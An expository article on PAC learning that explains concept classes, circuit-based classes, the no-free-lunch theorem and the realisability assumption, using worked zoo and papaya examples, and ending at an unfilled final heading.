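# Concept classes and the realisability assumption in PAC learning: why learnability depends on the complexity of the target class

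## The learning model and its parts

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples. A program receives inputs that an unknown rule has labelled yes or no, and must produce its own rule that labels new inputs almost as well. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the model in 1984 in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and it became the founding model of computational learning theory, the study of how much data and computing time learning takes.

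The realisability assumption is that the unknown rule belongs to the concept class, a set of rules that the program's designer knows beforehand. Nearly everything in the theory depends on which class that is. In his survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Rocco Servedio describes the central question as which functions efficient algorithms can and cannot learn.

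### Inputs, rules and examples

Suppose a zoo records n yes/no attributes for each animal. Let x₁ mean "has a trunk", x₂ "is large", x₃ "is grey", x₄ "has big ears", x₅ "has feathers", and so on. A string of n bits then describes each animal, and the *input space* is the set {0,1}ⁿ of all such strings, which has 4,096 members when n = 12.

A *concept* is a function f from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. For example, the concept "elephant" assigns 1 to the strings that describe elephants and 0 to the rest. The concept that labels the data is the *target function*. With twelve attributes, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ concepts, a number with 1,234 digits, and most of them have no description shorter than a list of all their values.

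A *concept class* C can be any set of concepts, but in practice researchers study sets whose members share a simple form. The standard first example is the class of conjunctions, rules such as "has a trunk AND is large AND has no feathers". Each of the n attributes can appear as it is, appear negated, or be left out, so there are 3ⁿ conjunctions. For n = 12, assuming that the elephant rule is a conjunction reduces the number of candidates from 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ to 531,441.

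Some animals turn up more often than others. A probability distribution D over the input space records how often, and the learner does not know it. The *example source*, usually written EX(f, D), works like a button. Each press picks an input x at random according to D, independently of earlier presses, and returns the pair (x, f(x)). After some number of presses the learner stops, computes, and outputs a *hypothesis* h, which is again a function from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. The *error* of h is the chance that it mislabels the next input:

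error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x picked according to D.

The training examples and the test examples are drawn from the same distribution D. Servedio explains why with the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, knowledge that may be of no use in a rain forest. Because error is measured under D, a hypothesis with error 0.01 can be wrong on most of the 4,096 strings, provided those strings have a total probability of only 0.01.

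### The definition

An algorithm A PAC learns the class C using a *hypothesis class* H (the set of rules it may output) if there are functions m(n, ε, δ) and t(n, ε, δ) such that the following holds for every target f in C, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given ε, δ and access to EX(f, D), A draws at most m(n, ε, δ) examples, runs for at most t(n, ε, δ) steps and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs an h in H with error at most ε.

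The number m is the *sample complexity*. Learning is *efficient* if m and t grow no faster than some polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target's description.

The definition introduces the algorithm before the target, so one algorithm must learn every function in the class. If the target came first, the algorithm could be chosen to fit it, and every function would be learnable. As Pitt and Valiant observed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), any single concept is trivially learnable by an algorithm with a "hardcoded" description of it, which ignores the data and outputs that description. This holds however complex the function is, so researchers ask whether a class is learnable rather than whether a given function is. Similarly, finding the best move in one particular chess position is never a hard problem, since some program already contains that move,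 and the problem becomes hard only when one program must handle every position. Rivest (1987) noted in *Learning Decision Lists* that identifying a function from examples is trivial when no other function is possible.

The distribution also comes after the algorithm and the function m, so a user can work out how many examples to collect before knowing anything about where they will come from. Theorists have studied what happens if the sample size may instead depend on D. *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* (2022) notes that one can then look for a single algorithm that learns every class at once. If the inputs are whole numbers, for example, the algorithm can memorise every label it meets. For any one distribution, enough examples will cover nearly all of the probability, but that may take a thousand examples for one distribution and a trillion for another, and no number is enough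 for all of them. The concept class then no longer affects whether learning succeeds, but there is no advance guarantee of how many examples it will take. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) calls PAC learning's uniformity over distributions very pessimistic, because the worst distribution can change as the sample grows. A learner facing one fixed distribution may improve much faster than the PAC bound suggests.

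Because D can be any distribution, this is called the *distribution-free* model. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) uses a more flexible form that specifies a set of permitted distributions as well as a concept class. Allowing only the uniform distribution, for instance, gives an easier problem.

The definition uses two tolerances, ε and δ, because a sample can mislead the learner in two ways. The first is by missing rare cases. Suppose one animal in a million is an elephant without a trunk. A sample of a thousand animals will almost certainly not include one, so no algorithm can guarantee to classify it correctly. ε allows for this mistake because the case is so rare. The second is by being unrepresentative as a whole. The source might, by chance, return the same grey elephant a thousand times in a row, leaving the learner with almost no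 information about other animals, and its hypothesis may then be terrible. No choice of ε prevents this, so the definition can only require that it happen with probability at most δ.

The failure probability δ is much easier to reduce than the error ε. If a learner that succeeds with probability 0.9 is run six times on separate samples, all six runs will fail only once in a million tries. A modest number of further examples is then enough to identify a good hypothesis among the six. In general, the resources needed grow only with log(1/δ), so Servedio omits δ from most statements of results. Reducing ε is harder, but in the distribution-free model a learnable class can always be learned with resources polynomial in 1/ε by *boosting*, which combines many mediocre hypotheses into an accurate one.

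Learnability results depend on how a class's members are written down as well as on the class itself. On a finite input space every class is learnable in principle, as Rivest noted, because the learner can wait until it has seen every input. For n = 100 that means about 10³⁰ inputs, so the interesting question is whether a class is *easily* learnable. An OR of a billion conjunctions takes a long time just to write down, so the learner's running time should be allowed to grow polynomially with the target's description size as well as with n. But if each function is described by its complete table of 2ⁿ values, a running time polynomial in the description size is already exponential in n, and all Boolean functions then count as efficiently learnable, as *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) remarks.

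The definition also involves a choice of hypothesis class H, the set of hypotheses the learner may output. A learner is *proper* if every hypothesis it outputs belongs to C, so a proper learner for conjunctions must output a conjunction. An *improper* learner may output hypotheses outside C. Pitt and Valiant wrote "F is learnable by G", where F is the class of possible targets and G is the class of permitted hypotheses. Enlarging F makes the task harder if G is fixed, while enlarging G makes it easier if F is fixed. Even an improper learner must output a hypothesis that is quick to evaluate. Otherwise it could return the raw examples with the instruction "search for a rule that fits these, then apply it", which would leave all the work of learning to whoever evaluates the hypothesis.

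### Circuits and the classes built from them

The field uses a measure from complexity theory to compare how simple classes are. A *Boolean circuit* is a network of *gates* without loops. Input gates carry the bits x₁ to xₙ, each inner gate computes AND, OR or NOT of its inputs, and one output gate gives the result. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The rule "trunk AND large AND no feathers" uses three input gates, one NOT gate and two AND gates with two inputs each, so it has size 6 and depth 2. A *formula* is a circuit in which no gate's result is used twice, that is, an ordinary expression with brackets.

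A single circuit handles inputs of only one length, so to study growing n we take a family of circuits, one for each n, and ask how fast their size increases. Goldberg and colleagues suggest picturing a small circuit as a compressed version of the function's table of 2ⁿ values, from which we can read any entry on demand.

Valiant had a practical reason for choosing propositional logic as the language of concepts. The best-known expert systems of the day, DENDRAL and MYCIN, stored their hand-written knowledge as rules essentially no stronger than propositional logic, and it seemed overambitious to expect more from a learning program than people had managed by programming. Valiant called it a "crucial and controversial question" whether propositional logic is enough to represent knowledge.

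The table lists the classes that matter most in the theory. A *literal* is a variable or its negation. The symbol ∧ means AND, ∨ means OR, ¬ means NOT, and ⊕ means "exclusive or".

| Class | Form of the rule | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | AND of literals | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₅ |
| k-CNF | AND of any number of clauses, each an OR of at most k literals | (x₁ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₅), with k = 2 |
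| DNF | OR of conjunctions, called terms; its size is the number of terms | (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) |
| k-decision lists | "If, else if, else" rules; each test is a conjunction of at most k literals | if x₅ then 0, else if x₁ then 1, else 0, with k = 1 |
| Decision trees | Branching tests of single variables, with an output at each leaf | if x₁ then output x₂, else output x₃ |
| k-juntas | Any function of at most k of the n variables | (x₁ ∧ ¬x₃₇₅) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₈₈₈), with k = 3 and n = 1,000 |
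| Parities | Is the number of ones among certain variables odd? | x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ |
| Halfspaces | Weighted sum compared with a threshold | 3x₁ + x₂ + x₄ − 2x₅ ≥ 3 |
| Constant-depth circuits | A fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, each with any number of inputs; polynomial size | ((x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄)) ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₅), depth 3 |
| Polynomial-size circuits | Any circuit with at most nᵈ gates, for a fixed d | the middle bit of the product of two n/2-bit numbers |

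Halfspaces are perhaps the most natural of these for everyday categories. In Pitt and Valiant's example, an animal counts as an elephant if it has at least 5 of 12 features, such as a trunk, big ears, large size and grey colour. No single feature is necessary, so a conjunction could not express this rule.

A *k-DNF* formula can have any number of terms, each with at most k literals, whereas a *k-term DNF* formula has at most k terms, each of any length.

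Many of the classes are subsets of others, and most of the proofs rewrite a function from one form into another. Multiplying out the brackets turns a k-term DNF into a k-CNF. For example, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) is the same function as (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₄). A k-junta is a decision tree of depth at most k, because the tree can test the k relevant variables one after another. A tree of depth k is both a k-DNF, with one term for each leaf that outputs 1, and a k-CNF, with one clause to exclude each leaf that outputs 0. The tree in the table becomes (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃) as a DNF and (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) as a CNF.

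Decision lists include all of these. Rivest introduced them and showed that k-decision lists include every k-DNF and every k-CNF. Each term of a k-DNF becomes a test with output 1, and the default is 0. For a k-CNF, each test checks whether one clause fails and outputs 0 if it does, and the default is 1. Rivest also stated that for k below n (and n above 2) some k-decision lists are neither k-DNF nor k-CNF, but his proof relied on a false claim. It assumed that a function has no k-DNF form if it has a prime implicant (a term that forces the value 1, and stops doing so if any literal is dropped) with more than k literals. The function (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅) is a counterexample, since it is a 3-DNF but has the prime implicant x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅, which has 4 literals. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found the error and proved a stronger theorem that implies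 Rivest's result.

Halfspaces include some of this family, such as the conjunctions and the 1-decision lists. The list in the table, for example, is the halfspace 2x₁ − 4x₅ ≥ 1, where the earlier test gets the heavier weight and so overrules the later one. But halfspaces do not include even the parity of two variables. Whatever the weights, the weighted sums for inputs 01 and 10 have the same total as those for 00 and 11, so the first pair cannot both lie above a threshold while the second pair both lie below it.

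Parity is also hard to represent in most of the other classes. A DNF for the parity of n variables needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, and no constant-depth circuit of polynomial size computes it. A general circuit can compute it with a chain of n − 1 exclusive-ors, each built from a few gates.

Circuits define a series of increasingly expressive classes beyond the simple formulas. Constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates form AC⁰, which contains all DNFs with polynomially many terms and hence all decision trees with polynomially many leaves. Adding threshold gates, each of which computes a halfspace of its inputs, gives TC⁰. Goldberg and colleagues describe TC⁰ circuits as a discrete analogue of neural networks. TC⁰ contains the parities and the halfspaces, and lies inside P/poly, the class of functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute.

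Because of these containments, an algorithm that learns a larger class also learns the smaller classes inside it, as long as its hypothesis can take any form. For example, an algorithm that learns k-decision lists also learns k-CNF, since every k-CNF target is a k-decision list, but the hypothesis it outputs is a k-decision list. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can learn a class using any form of hypothesis, none can learn a larger class that contains it.

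### Where the model came from

The idea of fixing a class in advance is older than PAC learning. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied how a learner might acquire a language from a stream of its sentences. His abstract (reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) starts from a specified class of possible languages, from which the unknown one "is to be chosen". Gold's learner revises its guess as sentences arrive and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language for good. The theory concerns what is computable at all and sets no limit on how long the learner may take.

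Statistics provided a theory of how much data is enough. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed when the frequencies observed in a sample come close to the true probabilities for a whole class of events at once. Their work gave rise to the VC dimension, a measure of a class's richness. The theory did not address how much computation learning takes.

Valiant counted both the examples and the computational steps a learner needs. His 1984 paper defines a program as having learned a skill if it acquired it "by any means other than explicit programming". The program must learn in a polynomial number of steps, and it must do so for whole classes of concepts that can be characterised and are rich enough to be useful for general knowledge. The limit on steps changes whether some classes count as learnable. Polynomially many examples are enough to identify any polynomial-size circuit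 to within ε, so the class of such circuits is learnable if only data is counted. But Valiant already pointed to cryptography as evidence that there is no fast method for finding a circuit that fits the examples.

The model in Valiant's 1984 paper differs somewhat from the one textbooks now attribute to it. Valiant's learner received only positive examples, and some of their attributes could be missing. It could also make *membership queries*, which asked for the label of an input it chose. Its hypothesis could have no false positives, and a single parameter served as both ε and δ. Valiant mentioned two-sided error as a possible variant.

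*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference affects which classes are learnable. One example is the class over {0,1}ⁿ that contains the rule "always yes" and, for each input, the rule that says yes to everything except that input. This class is very easy to learn in today's model. A negative example identifies the exception, and if none turns up, "always yes" is accurate enough. Under the 1984 rules the class is not learnable, even with unlimited computing time. The learner never sees the exception among its positive examples, yet it must say yes to nearly everything else without ever saying yes to the exception. To find the exception by queries, it may have to try almost all 2ⁿ inputs. Halfspaces over {0,1}ⁿ include all of these rules, so they are not learnable in the original model either. Most later work,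 including nearly all of the results on which classes are easy or hard to learn, uses the two-sided version with complete examples of both kinds.

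## Why learning needs some regularity in the data

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no single algorithm can learn every function from a modest number of examples, so we need to assume something about the target. The theorem concerns only one of three kinds of data that can make learning fail, and the three are easy to confuse.

Suppose the zoo's staff label each animal by tossing a coin, with a fresh toss every time. No target function exists, because the same string of attributes can be labelled yes on one occasion and no on another. Past labels don't help predict new ones, even for animals the learner has already seen, and every hypothesis has error 1/2. Servedio uses fresh coin tosses to explain why learning requires some "signal in the data".

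Suppose instead that the staff toss a coin once for each of the 4,096 possible strings, write the results in a book, and use the book to label every animal. Now there is a target function, and a learner can memorise the entries it has seen, but those entries carry no information about the rest. After 1,000 different strings, 2³⁰⁹⁶ functions still agree with all the data, and exactly half of them output 1 on any given unseen string.

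The staff could also compute the labels with a pseudo-random function, a short program whose output looks like coin tosses. These labels follow a simple rule, and a learner with unlimited time could find it by trying every short program. No efficient learner can find it if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold. Unlimited computing time would not help with the book, because there the learner lacks information.

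### The theorem and its proof

The no-free-lunch theorem is about the book. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves a slightly more general form of the following statement:

*Take any learning algorithm A and any number m. On a space of 2m equally likely inputs there is a target function f such that, when A receives m random examples of f, its hypothesis has error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.*

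The proof starts by choosing the target at random, with a fair coin toss to label each of the 2m inputs, so all 2²ᵐ labellings are equally likely. We then draw m examples, run A on them, and test its hypothesis h on a new input x, also drawn at random from the 2m.

The m examples cover at most m different inputs, so with probability at least 1/2 the learner has never seen x. In that case the label of x is a coin toss that had no influence on anything A received, and h(x) is wrong with probability exactly 1/2. This is true however clever A is and however long it runs. If x was among the examples, assume generously that h gets it right. Altogether,

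expected error ≥ 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

(Some inputs turn up more than once in the sample, so for large m the true minimum is about 0.30, but 1/4 is enough.)

This figure is an average over both targets and samples. An average cannot exceed every number that goes into it, so at least one target f has an expected error of 1/4 or more over the samples alone. This f is a fixed function, not a random one, and A learns it badly. Mathematicians call this way of proving that something exists the *probabilistic method*.

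The last step turns the expected error into a probability of failure. Let p be the probability that the error is above 1/8. When that happens the error is at most 1, and otherwise it is at most 1/8, so

1/4 ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7. Nothing depends on these particular constants. Hazan and Schvartzman (2016), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, use the same argument to get an error of at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10.

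In the zoo example, no algorithm can learn the class of all functions of twelve attributes from 2,048 examples with error at most 1/8 and probability of failure at most 1/10. With 100 attributes, even 2⁹⁹ examples (about 6 × 10²⁹) are too few. If the input space is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough, so the class of all functions is not PAC learnable.

The proof requires only that the class can label some set of 2m inputs in every possible way. Learning can therefore fail for the same reason even when the class does not contain every function.

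### What the theorem rules out

The target f in the theorem depends on both the algorithm and the sample size. So the theorem rules out an algorithm with a single sample size that is enough for every target. A different algorithm may still learn f perfectly, such as one with f hardcoded, and the same algorithm may learn f from more data. After 40,000 examples drawn uniformly from the zoo's book, even a learner that only memorises labels will almost certainly have memorised nearly all of them. The theorem also doesn't prevent an algorithm from learning conjunctions, because they cannot produce most of the labellings that the proof relies on.

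In David Wolpert's well-known 1996 version of the no free lunch theorem, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes it, every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen inputs when all possible yes/no labellings are weighted equally. On this measure, a learner that always bets against the pattern in its data does as well as one that follows it. Wolpert's conclusion is about this equally weighted average. The PAC version uses the weighting only to find a bad target, and the weighting does not appear in the result.

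People sometimes draw much larger conclusions from the no-free-lunch theorem. Sutherland mentions a website's claim that it "calls the whole of science into question", and a story in which some scientists asked a famous machine-learning theorist for help. The theorist supposedly replied that, because of the theorem, someone who knew nothing about their field had nothing useful to offer. Sutherland answers that the world is not uniformly random, and that experience shows some hypothesis classes work better than others.

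### Nearest neighbours and universal consistency

The *k-nearest-neighbour* rule, a very simple method, looks like a counterexample. It stores all its examples and labels a new input by a majority vote of the labels of the k closest stored inputs. In 1977 the statistician Charles Stone proved that this rule is *universally consistent*, meaning that for every probability distribution, its error approaches that of the best possible rule as the number of examples grows. Until then, nobody knew whether any universally consistent classifier existed (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, *Statistical Learning Theory*, 2008).

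For this to work, k must grow with the number of examples, but more slowly. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show what goes wrong with k = 1. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each label is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the input. The best rule always outputs 1 and has error 0.1. The one-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest example, so it is wrong whenever that label differs from the true one. This happens with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and more data does not reduce it. With 100 neighbours, the majority label is almost always 1, so the error is close to 0.1.

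Stone's theorem is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because universal consistency allows the necessary sample size to depend on the distribution and the target. With 1,000 examples, the nearest-neighbour rule fails on some labelling of 2,000 inputs. With 100,000 examples, it learns that labelling but fails on some labelling of 200,000 inputs.

The rule therefore converges for every distribution, but at no guaranteed speed. *A Theory of Universal Learning* cites a result of Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi that the class of all measurable functions requires *arbitrarily slow rates*. This means that for any learner and any rate of convergence to zero, there is a distribution on which the learner's error falls more slowly than that rate. The rate could be as slow as 1/log₂ log₂ m, which is still 0.15 after 10³⁰ examples. A user with a million examples therefore learns nothing from Stone's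 theorem about how good the current hypothesis is. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a similar no-free-lunch result holds for a guarantee of intermediate strength, in which the sample size may depend on the target but not on the distribution.

Nearest neighbours learns quickly when inputs that are close together tend to have the same label, which is an assumption about the target. The parity of all twelve attributes violates this assumption as badly as possible, since changing any one attribute changes the label. If the rule is given every string except one and k is 11, all the neighbours of the missing string have the opposite label, so the vote is unanimous and wrong.

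### The objection from compressible data

Goldblum and colleagues object that the uniform average over all functions has little to do with real problems. They measure the difference by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given string of bits. There are few short programs, so nearly all strings are incompressible. The chance that a random string can be shortened by k bits or more is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ. If the 4,096 labels in the zoo's book were random, the chance of shortening them by even 100 bits would be below one in 10²⁹. But if the labels follow a conjunction, 20 bits are enough to specify it, and a short fixed program can then print all 4,096 labels.

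Goldblum and colleagues use a standard coding trick to connect compression to learning. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label takes about 0.15 bits to store instead of 1. Any classifier that does better than guessing therefore saves some space per label, and with enough data the savings exceed the length of the classifier's own program. This leads to their version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough dataset with incompressible labels.

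They then used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. For most of the tabular datasets they tested, and for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the compressed labels took up much less space than a plain list, even counting the size of the network. This is almost never possible with uniformly random labels. They conclude that the theorems' assumptions are "completely misaligned with the real world" and should play no part in discussions of how to build models.

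This is a convincing reply to Wolpert's average, but it has less force against the PAC version, whose conclusion does not assume that targets are random. Fewer than 2ˢ⁺¹ functions have programs of at most s bits, so assuming that the target has a short program already means assuming that it belongs to a particular finite concept class. The evidence from compression supports such an assumption but does not remove the need for one. The assumption is also not enough for efficient learning, because pseudo-random functions have short programs too.

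Which hypothesis counts as simplest can also depend on the programming language used to describe it. Scott Aaronson discusses this problem in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using a riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose "grue" means "green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards", and "bleen" means "blue before January 1, 2030, and green afterwards". Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems the simpler hypothesis, but in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" it becomes "all emeralds are grue before January 1, 2030, and then bleen afterwards". Aaronson replies that changing the vocabulary typically lengthens descriptions by only a constant, which matters less as learning problems get larger.

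That is true if we choose the two languages first and then let the data grow. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that if the data come first, the complexities that two languages assign to them can differ by any amount. A learner with a fixed dataset is in the second situation, so the choice of language remains a substantive assumption. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also treats this choice as part of the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes the learner prefer some rules to others before it sees data.

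Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 for predicting sequences of bits, avoids choosing a class by considering all programs at once and giving shorter ones more weight. It eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly, but no computer can carry it out. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument of Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can predict every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can write a program that runs it at each step and outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely (either one, if there is a tie). The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, little longer than the predictor's own code, yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Every computable learner therefore fails on some regular data as well as on random data.

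### Hume's problem of induction

Learning from data raises David Hume's question of why we should expect unseen cases to resemble those we have seen. Even if all 500 ravens we have seen were black, logic does not require the next one to be black. Arguing that such patterns have continued in the past relies on the same kind of inference we are trying to justify.

Aaronson argues that PAC learning deserves philosophers' attention because it describes a class of situations where induction is "*guaranteed to work* with high probability". For a learner who has seen 500 black ravens, the PAC guarantee requires that all the ravens, including the next one, are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true rule belongs to the chosen class. Under the sampling conditions, if more than 1% of ravens were not black, the chance of drawing 500 black ones in a row would be less than 0.7%. The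 condition on the class is needed because rules such as "these 500 ravens are black and all the others are green" fit the sample as well as "all ravens are black" does. A learner that admits every rule of this kind will always find some that fit the sample and fail everywhere else. If the class is too rich, Aaronson writes, the learner is in the position Hume described, with no grounds for predicting the next raven's colour.

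Aaronson thinks the most serious weakness of the PAC model is its requirement that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. This requirement fits a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not Einstein predicting phenomena unlike any observed before.

The theory also does not explain why the true rule should belong to the chosen class. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that the no-free-lunch argument also applies to the natural answer, that similar classes have worked before. A learner that has solved many problems, and knows the whole target function of each, must still predict the next target from the earlier ones. This is another learning problem, with whole functions in place of labels, and the same counting shows that every possible next function is compatible with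 equally many continuations of the record. They put the question "low complexity relative to what, and why" to Goldblum and colleagues. They propose a form of Solomonoff induction with access to all the information its user already has. They prove that no predictor anyone could realistically build would do much better, but this does not guarantee that its predictions will be accurate.

Choosing a small class is not enough either, as another of their examples shows. An unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, with arithmetic modulo 19 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19), and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The class of functions ax + b and the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b each have 361 members. In the first class, f(x) = x fits the data and predicts f(0) = 0, while in the second, f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits equally well and predicts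 f(0) = 9. Because the classes are the same size, size gives no reason to prefer the first, even though the second looks contrived. The VC dimension has the same limitation, since reversing the answers of every rule in a class of yes/no rules on some fixed set of inputs leaves it unchanged. Both measures describe how varied a class is, regardless of what kind of rules it contains.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that learning theory can be useful without answering Hume's problem of induction. In their view, the no-free-lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that takes in only data, whereas most standard algorithms also require a *model*, which in PAC learning is the concept class. We can reasonably ask such an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to the model it receives. A guarantee for learning conjunctions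 is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because it covers only targets that are conjunctions.

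## What the realisability assumption says

A promise that the target is a conjunction is one case of the realisability assumption. To state the assumption in general, let the example source return pairs (x, y) from some joint distribution over inputs and labels, without supposing that any function computes y from x. Realisability for a class C then means that

Pr[h(x) = y] = 1 for some rule h in C.

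*Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 2* (van Erven, 2026) states the assumption in this form. Only inputs that can occur matter. The rule "at least 5 of 12 elephant features" is not a conjunction, but in a zoo where the elephants are the only animals with trunks, the conjunction "has a trunk" labels every animal correctly. The assumption therefore holds there for the class of conjunctions.

### Three claims in one

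The realisability assumption combines three claims: the input determines the label, the function that maps inputs to labels belongs to C, and the learner is given C. The formula covers only the first two. The third comes from the definition of PAC learning, which fixes C before anyone designs the algorithm.

Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to predict whether a papaya will be tasty from its colour and softness. Each hypothesis in the class is a rectangle, which classifies a papaya as tasty if its colour lies between two limits and its softness between two others.

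Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, and then the input does not determine the label. Suppose 90% of the papayas inside a certain rectangle are tasty, and 10% of those outside it are. The best possible rule predicts "tasty" inside the rectangle and "not tasty" outside it. This rule is in the class, which the newcomer knows, but it is wrong about one papaya in ten, so realisability fails.

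Taste might instead depend entirely on colour and softness, with the tasty papayas filling a disc. The input now determines the label, but no rectangle matches the disc. A learner that outputs rectangles will keep making mistakes near the disc's edge, however many papayas the newcomer tastes.

Finally, the tasty papayas may fill a rectangle without the newcomer knowing to look for one. If every region is a candidate, the papayas tasted so far don't determine the taste of any other kind. Knowing that the target belongs to *some* small class doesn't help, because every function f belongs to the class {f}. Ben David (2024) accordingly describes relaxing realisability as the case where the learner has no prior knowledge of a class that contains the target.

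### From seen labels to unseen ones

Two input bits are enough to show how the assumption makes learning possible. A learner has seen that 11 has label 1 and that 10 and 01 have label 0, but it has never seen 00. Of the 16 functions of two bits, two fit these labels:

| Input | Label seen | x₁ ∧ x₂ | "x₁ equals x₂" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | none | 0 | 1 |

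They disagree on 00, so without a promise the three labels give no information about the fourth.

Now suppose that the target is a conjunction. There are nine conjunctions of two variables, counting the empty one, which always outputs 1. The label of 11 eliminates every conjunction with a negated variable and leaves "always 1", x₁, x₂ and x₁ ∧ x₂. The label of 10 eliminates "always 1" and x₁, and the label of 01 eliminates x₂. Only x₁ ∧ x₂ remains, so the label of 00 must be 0.

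This deduction is only as reliable as its premise. If the learner assumes instead that the target is a parity function or the negation of one, there are eight candidates, and only "x₁ equals x₂", the negation of x₁ ⊕ x₂, fits the same three labels. The learner would then deduce that 00 has label 1.

With more attributes, the learner can use the same reasoning to settle many inputs at once. In the zoo with twelve attributes, a single animal labelled "elephant" reduces the 531,441 conjunctions to 4,096, because each attribute can now appear in the rule only as this elephant has it, or not at all. Suppose a second elephant differs from the first in five attributes. Those five cannot appear in the rule, so 2⁷ = 128 conjunctions remain. All of them output 1 on the 32 strings that share the other seven attributes with both elephants, so the learner now knows the labels of 30 strings it has never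 seen. The 128 conjunctions still give different outputs on other strings, and the learner needs more examples to decide between them.

### Some neighbouring ideas

*Zero training error* means that a hypothesis makes no mistakes on the sample. Under realisability, the class contains such a hypothesis with probability 1. But a hypothesis with zero training error can still be useless. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a rule that memorises the papayas tasted so far and labels all others "not tasty". If colour and softness vary continuously and half of all papayas are tasty, this rule has training error 0 and true error 1/2. They show that a polynomial compared with a threshold can express the rule, so a learner that may choose any polynomial could choose this one.

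Realisability, which restricts the source of the labels, is easy to confuse with *proper learning*, which restricts the learner's output. Textbooks often use one letter, H, for both the class that contains the target and the class that contains the output. Van Erven's basic definition uses H this way, and a separate definition of improper learning then drops the requirement that the output belong to H. If the target is a conjunction and the learner outputs a halfspace, the learning is improper, but realisability still holds for conjunctions.

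Noise-free labels are necessary for realisability but not sufficient. When the tasty papayas fill a disc, the labels contain no noise, but the assumption is still false for rectangles.

*A correct statistical model* is a different kind of prior knowledge. A statistician might assume that the chance of a papaya being tasty rises smoothly with its softness, according to a formula with two unknown parameters. Even if the formula is right, the labels are still partly random, so no yes/no rule has error zero. Many statistical models also describe how common each kind of input is, which realisability for an ordinary concept class does not restrict. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David list three forms of prior knowledge: that the distribution belongs to a known parametric family, that some rule in a known class has error zero, and, more weakly, that some rule in the class has a small error.

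If realisability holds for a class, it also holds for every class that contains it, since the same perfect rule is still available. A designer who doubts that one rectangle is enough can allow unions of two rectangles, or of ten. As long as the input determines the label, a large enough class makes the assumption true, but learning it takes more examples and more computing time. The class of all functions is always large enough, but the no-free-lunch theorem shows that it is not PAC learnable over an infinite domain.

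Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David express the trade-off by splitting the error of the learner's rule into two parts. The *approximation error* is the error of the best rule in the class, and the *estimation error* is the extra error from choosing a worse one. Realisability means the approximation error is zero. Enlarging the class can only reduce the approximation error, but it makes a bad choice more likely. If the input does not determine the label, no class is large enough to bring the approximation error to zero. The newcomer could then add a third measurement, such as the papaya's weight, but rules that use three measurements form a larger class than rules that use two.

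### Can data test the assumption?

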